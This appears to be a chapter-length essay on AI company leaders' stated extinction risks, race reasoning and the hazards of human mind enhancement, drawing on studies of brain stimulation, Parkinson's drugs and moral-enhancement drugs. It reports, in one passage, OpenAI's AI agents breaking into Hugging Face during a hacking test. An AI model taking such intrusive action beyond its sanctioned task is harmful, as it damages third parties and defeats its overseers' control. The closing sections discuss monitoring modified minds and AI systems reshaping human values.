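The physicists learned how much harm the bomb could do as they built it, and the biologists stopped because they didn't know how dangerous their experiments were. Several leaders of AI companies have publicly estimated the danger of AI and kept developing it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI was maybe 5% or maybe 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. Elon Musk said in 2024 that there was a 10% or 20% chance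 of AI ending humanity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Sam Altman of OpenAI gave no number in 2023, but described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

These are spoken guesses about different outcomes, so we can't compare them closely. But very few people would knowingly take a job with even a 5% chance of helping to kill everyone unless they had an excellent reason. These leaders mostly argue that if they don't build advanced AI, their competitors will. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI together that year. Amodei and others left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, and the company says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be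 at the frontier. Musk said when he launched xAI in 2023 that he would have liked to pause AI but didn't think a pause was realistic. These leaders also expect enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases.

The LessWrong commenter counted the status and money of leading such a company as a superstimulus. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% stake would have been worth $17.5 billion. The sale also gave Anthropic many new shareholders who might lose money if it delayed a product.

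None of this shows why anyone founded or runs an AI company. People who became rich by building AI may have wanted money, or to make AI safe, or both. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That is some evidence against greed, but not against a desire for status or influence, which people can keep while giving away their money. The study of German fighter pilots had a comparison group, but nobody has one for the handful of people who run AI companies.

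### "Someone worse would do it"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." AI companies also argue that whoever took their place would have been less careful. This can be a good argument, but it depends on assumptions that are easy to get wrong.

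Suppose your company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it were the first to build superhuman AI, and your only rival would have a 15% chance. (The numbers are invented.)

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| You stay out and the rival is certain to succeed | 15% |
| You stay out and the rival has an 80% chance of succeeding | 12% |
| You join, and each of you is equally likely to be first | 12.5% |
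| You join, and the race adds 3 points to each company's risk | 15.5% |

If the rival is certain to succeed, you make the world safer by joining, as long as the competition adds less than 2.5 points to each company's risk. If the rival might have failed had you stayed out, joining makes things slightly worse even when the race doesn't affect safety. You also have to be right that you are more careful than the rival. If four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. Each new company also gives the others another reason to hurry.

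The Manhattan Project began with the strongest version of the argument that if we don't build it, somebody worse will, because the rival was Hitler. The argument was sound if Germany was close to a bomb, and stopped applying when it wasn't. Scientists who joined for this reason therefore had a condition for stopping. Rotblat left when it was met, but Feynman forgot to reconsider. We could now ask the people who run AI companies what evidence would make them stop, write down their answers, and check later whether they kept to them, instead of guessing at their motives.

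If the leaders sincerely want to slow down but can't do so alone, the problem is a coordination failure. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if everybody else joined. Hockey players said much the same about helmets and confirmed this in secret ballots. The evidence from the AI industry is less consistent. Some companies have supported particular safety laws, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a campaign group that opposes many state AI laws.

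### Restraint and recklessness in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The company gave up a product because of a safety test despite being in a close race, which is evidence against the view that competition always overrides safety.

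The evidence on the other side also comes from OpenAI. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). No court has ruled on this. If the state is right, OpenAI was negligent, which could mean that its managers misjudged the danger or that they cared too little about it, and a court could find negligence without deciding which.

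The break-in also makes it harder to interpret OpenAI's decision to hold back its model. The decision came two months after a public embarrassment, when another accident would have been especially damaging. OpenAI may have acted out of concern for the public, fear of lawsuits or both. Fear of lawsuits still makes a company careful, so the motive matters less to the public than it might seem, but it does matter for predicting what the company would do if the threat of lawsuits went away.

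The record on advanced AI doesn't yet support a firm conclusion about the leaders' values. They can't claim to have overlooked the danger, because they described it themselves. But they may have misjudged how careful they are, or how likely their rivals were to succeed without them.

### Refusals that nobody recorded

Knowing how the first two stories ended makes it hard to judge the people in them fairly. If Germany had been a month from a bomb in December 1944, Rotblat would look reckless and Feynman's single-mindedness would look dutiful. If a cancer-causing microbe had escaped in 1976, Asilomar would be a famous example of scientists regulating themselves too leniently. Later recollections have a similar problem, since Feynman, Wilson and Rotblat were all explaining their conduct in the 1980s, after decades of living with nuclear weapons. The Franck Report and the Chicago ballot are better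 evidence because they date from before the outcome was known.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Suppose 100 scientists each have a chance to work on a dangerous project. Eighty refuse, and of the 20 who accept, five each cause a disaster. If historians hear about all five disasters but only one refusal in 20, they will know of five disasters and four refusals. Their readers will think that scientists usually go ahead, even though 80 of the 100 refused.

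Secrecy can make people's conduct look better or worse than it was. It hid the Soviet weapons programme for years, and it hides refusals too. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who didn't sign risked losing their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the policy, OpenAI dropped the threat. Other employees may also have left because they had lost confidence in the company, but kept quiet about it.

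Rotblat's refusal nearly went unrecorded as well. Security officers made him promise not to explain why he was leaving, so his colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A box with all his papers disappeared on the train to New York. He told the full story only in 1985, when an editor pressed him to write it down. His old professor Wertenstein, who had said in 1939 that he wouldn't work on a bomb, died in Budapest near the end of the war. We know about Wertenstein's refusal because Rotblat mentioned it to an interviewer fifty years later.

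## Human self-modification: arguments and medical evidence

Richard Feynman kept working on the atomic bomb because he forgot to ask whether he still had a good reason to. Someone who has altered their own brain could answer that question wrongly even if they remembered to ask it, because the alteration may have changed what they consider a good reason.

The LessWrong commenter expected people with sound common-sense morals to choose badly in many hypothetical cases where they could modify their own minds. Such cases would be unfamiliar to everyone. Common-sense morality has few rules about changing what you want, apart from warnings about drink and drugs, because people have had few ways to do it. The effects are also hard to foresee, since the brain uses the same chemicals for many purposes. And you can't reliably test new desires by trying them out, because you would be judging the result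 with those new desires.

### Gandhi and the murder pills

The best-known illustration comes from Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he is a pacifist and knows that people would die. Then he is offered $1 million for every weaker pill he takes, each of which would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. With 99% of his pacifism, he still wouldn't kill anybody, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts.

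Suppose Gandhi decides that he can safely take at most five pills. The Gandhi who then decides about a sixth will have only 95% of the original's reluctance and will care a little less about losing more of it. Alexander imagines that each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 percentage points less reluctant than he is now, but no more.

| Gandhi's current reluctance to murder | Lowest level he will accept | Money so far |
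|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | $0 |
| 95% | 90% | $5 million |
| 90% | 85% | $10 million |
| 50% | 45% | $50 million |
| 5% | 0% | $95 million |

After 20 decisions, each of which suited the man who made it, Gandhi has become the murderer he refused to become at the start.

Gandhi slides all the way down because he measures each change from his current self rather than his original one. Suppose he instead puts a price on the harm each pill might do, starting at $170,000 and rising by $170,000 with every pill. The fifth pill would cost him $850,000 and the sixth $1.02 million, so he plans to stop at five. But after five pills he cares only 95% as much, so the sixth now costs him $969,000 and he takes it. The seventh would cost him about $1.12 million even with his weaker concern, so he stops at six. He takes one more pill than he planned but doesn't slide all the way down. The slope is dangerous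 when people's concern weakens fast enough to offset the growing harm, or when they forget where they started.

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to set a limit before he takes any pills. He could swear an oath to stop at five, or give his most prized possessions to a friend who agrees to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the same Thomas Schelling who wrote about hockey helmets. The number five is fairly arbitrary, but once Gandhi has committed to it, taking a sixth pill would break his oath or destroy his possessions, which taking a fourth would not.

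The penalty must outweigh everything Gandhi would gain by breaking the limit, because the friend can destroy his possessions only once. If he wants five extra pills, possessions worth $2 million to him would stop him from taking one but not from taking all five. An oath works only if he still cares about keeping his word. These pills don't change that, but a pill that also made him less honest would weaken the oath.

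Gandhi could also foresee that taking the first pill would lead him to take all hundred, and so refuse it. He would stay a pacifist, but he would give up $5 million that he could have collected safely with a reliable commitment to stop.

### Enhancing people who already mean well

Some people who worry about AI see human enhancement as a route to safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an approach called augmentation, which starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more capable. This avoids having to build human values into a machine from scratch, but Bostrom warns that the process might corrupt the mind's original motives.

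Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came to support enhancement because they think the alternative is so bad. Their book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that if anyone builds superhuman AI, we will by default lose control of it. They want the world to stop building it, and favour making humans more intelligent so that somebody might eventually work out how to build it safely. The enhanced researchers wouldn't have to meet the sovereign standard, since they could work under ordinary laws and supervision.

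A LessWrong reader objected that anyone who fears machines smarter than people should also fear a person with an IQ of 300 and a normal drive for status. Another replied that people at least partly mean well, and probably still would if their brains weren't changed too radically, whereas a chatbot's good behaviour may come from something unrelated to kindness. This is a good reply about modest enhancements, but an IQ of 300 might require radical ones. Enhancement would also give people more power, even if their motives stayed the same. In Bendahan's experiments, leaders with more power were more likely to enrich themselves at their group's expense, including leaders who had started out honest.

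*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (June 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that people can control where their values drift much better than AI companies can control their models, because people can observe their own thoughts. It claims that "value stability scales with introspection", so anyone who boosts a person's intelligence should also boost their self-understanding. If part of the person's thinking took place in a computer connected to the brain, the computer would regularly translate its work back into natural brain activity so that the person could still sense what it was doing.

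The post's example of depression doesn't fit this theory very well. Depressed people often say that they want to enjoy the things they used to enjoy but can't make themselves do so. They know what has changed and which values they would like back, but introspection doesn't restore them. The post argues that better tools for altering the brain would supply the missing control, but the same tools would also make it easier to change values that were fine as they were.

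Under the plan, the enhanced people would also have to carry out a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that ends the danger from AI and gives humanity time to think about what it wants. The post suggests choosing people with long careers of helping others, interviewing their friends and relatives, and enhancing several people together so that no one person develops in a strange direction. It concedes that the average person's values aren't stable when they gain power, and that it offers no way to deal with traps that nobody can predict. In the comments, the author admitted to having no principled way to choose candidates.

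One commenter proposed looking for people who have kept promises at great personal sacrifice and without expecting a reward. They thought general kindness was less reliable, because it might turn into a theory that permits replacing existing people with happier ones. The author doubted this, because killing people is unkind. But a promise to particular people has an advantage over kindness, because those people can tell whether someone has kept it.

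### Would greater intelligence help?

There is good evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos sorted students into groups by their scores on an intelligence test, without telling them, and had them play games for money. In the main game, two students who cooperated earned 48 points each, and two who defected earned 25 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round, the same pair had a 75% chance of playing another, so a match lasted four rounds on average.

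Suppose that your partner will either cooperate until you defect, or defect whatever you do. Your average total for the match would be:

| | Partner cooperates until you defect | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate until your partner defects** | 192 | 87 |
| **You always defect** | 125 | 100 |

Cooperating is better if there is more than about a 16% chance that your partner is the cooperative kind. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains you 2 points immediately but loses you 23 in every later round.

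Proto and colleagues found that groups of students with higher and lower intelligence scores started out cooperating about equally often. The higher-scoring groups eventually cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, while the lower-scoring groups stayed at about 40%. Students in the lower-scoring groups were more likely to defect just after both partners had cooperated, which earned them 2 extra points but ended the cooperation. In games without this temptation, the groups did about equally well once they had settled on a pattern.

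However, the more intelligent students didn't seem to be nicer. Both groups were equally likely to say that they cooperated because it felt right. When the chance of another round fell to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. In the simplified game above, cooperating would then pay only if the chance of a cooperative partner were above about 38%. Intelligence helped these students avoid failures of judgement and coordination, but there is no sign that it improved their values. The students also already differed in intelligence, so the results don't prove that making someone more intelligent would have the same effect.

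Enhanced people would also have to cooperate with everyone else. When Proto and colleagues mixed students of different abilities, the less able did better than when grouped only with each other, and the more able cooperated about as much as in groups of their own. But the students did not know one another's intelligence. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues later told players about one another's intelligence (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*), and cooperation fell because the more intelligent trusted less able partners less. If enhanced people reacted the same way, society could become less cooperative even though its most capable members were better at cooperating.

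Intelligence helps much less against bias. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what you already believe. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed experiments on it in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* and found that more intelligent people showed it about as strongly as anyone else. In one experiment, American students read that a car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles. When the car was German, 78.4% wanted to ban it from American roads, but when it was American, only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent half of the students were just as biased as the other half.

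Most of these participants were at university, so the experiments compared very able people with fairly able ones. Other kinds of reasoning do improve with intelligence. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of 0.54 between general intelligence and a broad measure of rationality. Stanovich and colleagues reconcile these findings by noting that intelligent people are better at setting their opinions aside when told to, but no better at noticing that they should. Enhanced people would therefore still need others to challenge them, especially about whether their enhancement had gone well.

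### An electrode and a dial

Doctors have already changed people's desires by accident. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986), quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode deep in her brain, in the thalamus, to relieve chronic pain. The electrode also produced erotic sensations, and she could turn the current up with a dial. At her worst, she used it all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, tampered with the device to make it stronger, and kept using it despite several episodes of an abnormally fast heartbeat.

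At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. In effect she had tried Alexander's solution of giving something to a friend, and it failed because she could get the stimulator back by asking. She knew she was choosing badly by the standard she held in her clearer moments, so she didn't lack introspection.

The current also had effects that would have been hard to predict from the sensations. Portenoy and colleagues report that it weakened the left side of her body and worsened her verbal abilities, while her visual and spatial abilities improved.

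This case wasn't unique. Mind Hacks also mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who discovered in the 2000s that switching his implant on and off gave him a feeling like morphine. In the early 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath let two patients stimulate their own brains, and *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* reports that patients will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. So we can't assume that an enhanced person enjoys something just because they keep choosing it.

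Drugs for Parkinson's disease provide evidence from far more people. The disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and motivation. To move more easily, patients take drugs called dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine. But some develop impulse-control disorders, which *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) lists as pathological gambling, hypersexuality, impulsive shopping and binge eating.

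Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada at a single point in time, and found an impulse control disorder in 17.1% of those taking a dopamine agonist, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed patients for up to five years. Among those who had no disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of those who ever took an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never did. The 12.4% figure is rough because few patients had avoided the drugs, and the true rate could be from about 5% to 30%.

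Neither study assigned the drugs at random, so patients who took them may have differed in other ways. But Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders were more common with higher doses and longer treatment, and that they gradually went away after patients stopped the drugs. This pattern is hard to explain unless the drugs were responsible. A treatment for stiffness and tremor gave strong new urges to many of these patients, who were 62 on average and had decades to settle their habits.

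### Who should hold the controls?

Philosophers have proposed a test for whether a new desire is really yours. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes two common versions. In one, you act freely on a desire if you want that desire to move you. In the other, you must believe that what you desire is worth having. Portenoy's patient failed the first version whenever she begged someone to take the stimulator away. But a Gandhi who had taken all hundred pills might pass both, since he could sincerely approve of murder. The test can detect a compulsion, but not a change that also alters the values we use to judge our desires.

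Somebody unaffected by the change therefore needs the power to stop it. The commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* who favoured promise-keepers suggested making small changes to an existing mind rather than building a new one from scratch. The commenter also suggested that a person whose mind ran on a computer could leave behind an unmodified copy to examine the new version and undo the change if necessary. Several earlier versions could act as monitors or vote. The new version would have to be honest with them, or they would have nothing reliable to examine. The commenter doubted that any fixed formula could make self-improvement safe, and thought the rules would have to change as people learned more.

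The earlier copies should compare each new version with the original, not just with the version before it. If inspectors allow changes of up to 5% and check each of Gandhi's pills separately, every pill will pass. If they compare him with the original Gandhi, they will stop him at the sixth. But as the gap in intelligence widens, the original will find it harder to understand what the latest version is doing, so this check will become less reliable as the need for it grows.

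People with ordinary brains can't keep a spare copy of themselves, but they can let someone else control changes to their brains, and many patients with brain implants prefer this. In interviews for *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, 53.8% of patients gave reasons for wanting no control over their stimulators at the start, and 76.9% did six months later. They trusted their medical team and worried about harming themselves or breaking the device. They don't seem to have been thinking about temptation, but leaving control to doctors also protects them from it, provided that the doctors refuse requests more firmly than the people around Portenoy's patient did.

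### Drugs for better morals

So far the worry has been that people will damage good values by accident. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think we should also try to improve our values on purpose. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved for small groups with simple tools, that it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that more people will be able to cause a catastrophe as knowledge spreads.

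Persson and Savulescu argue that making people cleverer is dangerous unless they also become more moral. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one person in a million would release a plague if they could. That is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If one person in 100,000 has the skill, and skill is unrelated to malice, there is about an 8% chance that anyone has both. If enhancement or education gave the skill to one person in 1,000, we should expect about eight such people. Persson and Savulescu want research into biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, alongside moral education.

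The philosopher John Harris argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that there is no virtue in doing what you must, so people need to remain free to do wrong. This is a strong objection to a treatment that makes wrongdoing impossible, but a weak one to a treatment that makes people a little kinder, since some people are naturally kind and we don't consider them less free for it. Harris thought better reasoning was the most promising kind of moral enhancement, but relying on it is risky if intelligent people are as biased towards their own side as everyone else.

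Experiments with citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain, show how complicated a moral drug might be. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave it to healthy volunteers and asked them about dilemmas such as killing an innocent person to save five others. Compared with a placebo and another drug, citalopram made them more likely to forbid the harmful act, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. The drug seemed to strengthen the kind of gut feeling that cousin_it trusted more than reflection.

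The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If somebody keeps £8 and offers you £2, you can punish them by refusing, which leaves you both with nothing. Volunteers on citalopram refused fewer unfair offers. Persson and Savulescu wanted people to have both more altruism and a stronger sense of justice, but this drug seems to have made people gentler and less willing to enforce fairness. It also had a larger effect on volunteers who already had a lot of empathy, so people with little empathy, who most need the drug, might benefit least.

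A later experiment used real pain. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, had volunteers make 172 choices between money for themselves and electric shocks for either themselves or an anonymous stranger. The shocks were mildly painful, and the computer carried out one of the choices at the end. Leaving out an adjustment for the fact that people dislike losses more than they like gains, the researchers assumed that the value of a deal was

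(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks,

where κ is the weight that a person gives to pain. Someone is indifferent when the extra money per shock equals κ/(1 − κ).

| | Price per shock to oneself | Price per shock to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |

At these prices, a typical volunteer on the placebo would need at least £2.20 to give the stranger five more shocks, while one on citalopram would need £3.65. An offer of £3 would therefore persuade only the volunteer on the placebo. Most people in the placebo groups were more reluctant to hurt a stranger than themselves. Citalopram didn't increase this difference, so it made people more averse to harm in general, not more altruistic.

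Crockett and colleagues gave other volunteers levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that the body turns into dopamine. It reduced the extra concern people showed for the stranger, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment than people on the placebo. This evidence is weaker, because the difference between the two drugs' effects on concern for the stranger could be due to chance. But it suggests that levodopa might slightly alter how someone treats other people. Both experiments tested single doses, and people who take a drug for years may respond differently.

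Harris and Sarah Chan argued that an aversion to harm could be harmful. They asked whether Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253, would have acted if he had been more averse to hurting people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence was about harming innocent people, and that the other passengers stayed in their seats because they were afraid, not because they thought it would be wrong to attack a terrorist. The reply is fair, but the 2015 experiment found that citalopram made people more cautious generally, which might also stop a passenger from acting.

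Persson and Savulescu's proposal also depends on who decides what counts as an improvement. In 1972 Heath implanted electrodes in the brain of a 24-year-old gay man and tested whether pleasurable stimulation would get him to have sex with a female prostitute. Mind Hacks calls the study a "success" that became infamous. The man had consented, and the experiment did what Heath intended, but most people today would say his sexuality had not needed improving.

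### Why haven't we evolved this already?

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed a way to find the hidden drawbacks of modifying humans. They ask why, if a change would be an improvement, we haven't already evolved to be that way. They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so that a trait whose drawbacks once outweighed its benefits is now worth having. Evolution may have favoured something that we don't value. Or evolution may have been unable to reach the change through small steps that were each useful.

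There is a reasonable explanation for why evolution did not make us more intelligent. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a brain that needed more would have been a serious risk when food was scarce. It would be much less of a problem for somebody who lives near a supermarket. The case for pleasure on demand is weak, because an animal that could reward itself for nothing would soon stop looking for food, and Portenoy's patient neglected herself in much the same way. A stronger aversion to harm is harder to judge. Gentler ancestors might have lost fights. That matters less where police keep the peace, but it would still matter to someone in Schuringa's position.

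The test helps people decide which enhancements to be suspicious of, but it can't show that any is safe. A larger brain might have had drawbacks besides needing more food, and we may identify one reason why larger brains didn't evolve but miss another. The test is also of little use for judging treatments for disease, since natural selection never optimized the brains of people in their sixties with Parkinson's.

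### What people can change in 2026

Technology for deliberately changing minds is still limited. Embryo selection comes closest to raising intelligence, although parents use it to choose a child's genes, not to change themselves. A clinic tests several embryos from in vitro fertilisation and estimates each one's likely intelligence from thousands of genetic variants. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that choosing the top-scoring of ten embryos would raise the child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an American company, Heliospect, was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and suggesting a gain of more than six points.

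The gain depends on how well the test predicts intelligence and how many embryos there are to choose from. If it explains a share R² of the differences in IQ between people, the expected gain is roughly

15 × √(R²/2) × B,

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and B is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve is above average, in standard deviations. The division by 2 is there because siblings differ less than strangers. If R² is 10%, the results are:

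| Embryos | B | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 |

Having ten times as many embryos to choose from adds only about three points, and many couples get fewer than five usable ones. Selection can also have side effects, since some genetic variants associated with longer education are also associated with a higher risk of bipolar disorder. Even if the predictions were perfect, a child conceived in 2026 wouldn't be an adult until the mid-2040s, so embryo selection could produce the researchers Yudkowsky and Soares want only if the world stopped building superhuman AI for decades.

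The best-documented recent brain implants restore lost abilities. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues described a paralysed man whose implant turned his attempts to speak into words on a screen with about 97% accuracy. By September 2025 the company Neuralink had given implants to 12 people, who used them to control computers by thought. These devices detect what someone is trying to do and don't change what they want. The older electrodes and drugs are still better evidence about changing what people want. Copying a person into a computer is much further away. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

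### When AI systems can change what people want

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, worries about what will happen if alignment succeeds and the technology for changing what humans want then improves quickly. Superintelligent AI systems built to pursue whatever humans want might invent drugs, implants and genetic changes that can easily alter those wants. The systems would then have no fixed goal. Dearnaley compares this to attaching a weather vane to a self-driving car and programming the car to go wherever the vane points, when the car's own movement helps to turn the vane.

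People might approve of every change and still end up with values they would have rejected at the start, as with Gandhi's pills. If each change preserved 99% of what people cared about, and nothing they lost came back, only about 37% of their original values would be left after 100 changes. Dearnaley thinks there is roughly a 50% chance of losing human values in this way, but this is a guess, since nobody has observed such a society.

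Readers replied that a superintelligent AI that cared about people would notice the danger and act. This seems likely if the AI also cares about what people wanted in the past, but if it serves only their current wishes, it has no reason to object once they like what they have become. One reader thought AI systems should permanently freeze human values as soon as they can. On this view, new facts should change how we pursue our ultimate values but never those values themselves. Dearnaley answered that people can't neatly separate their ultimate values from how they pursue them, and thinks a permanent freeze would also be a mistake, because values often change for good reasons.

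An intermediate option is to let values change slowly and reversibly, and to keep comparing them with the original ones. This comparison can show how far people's values have moved, but not whether they were right to change them. If inspectors in 1800 had stopped every large change in the values of their time, they might have prevented the abolition of slavery.
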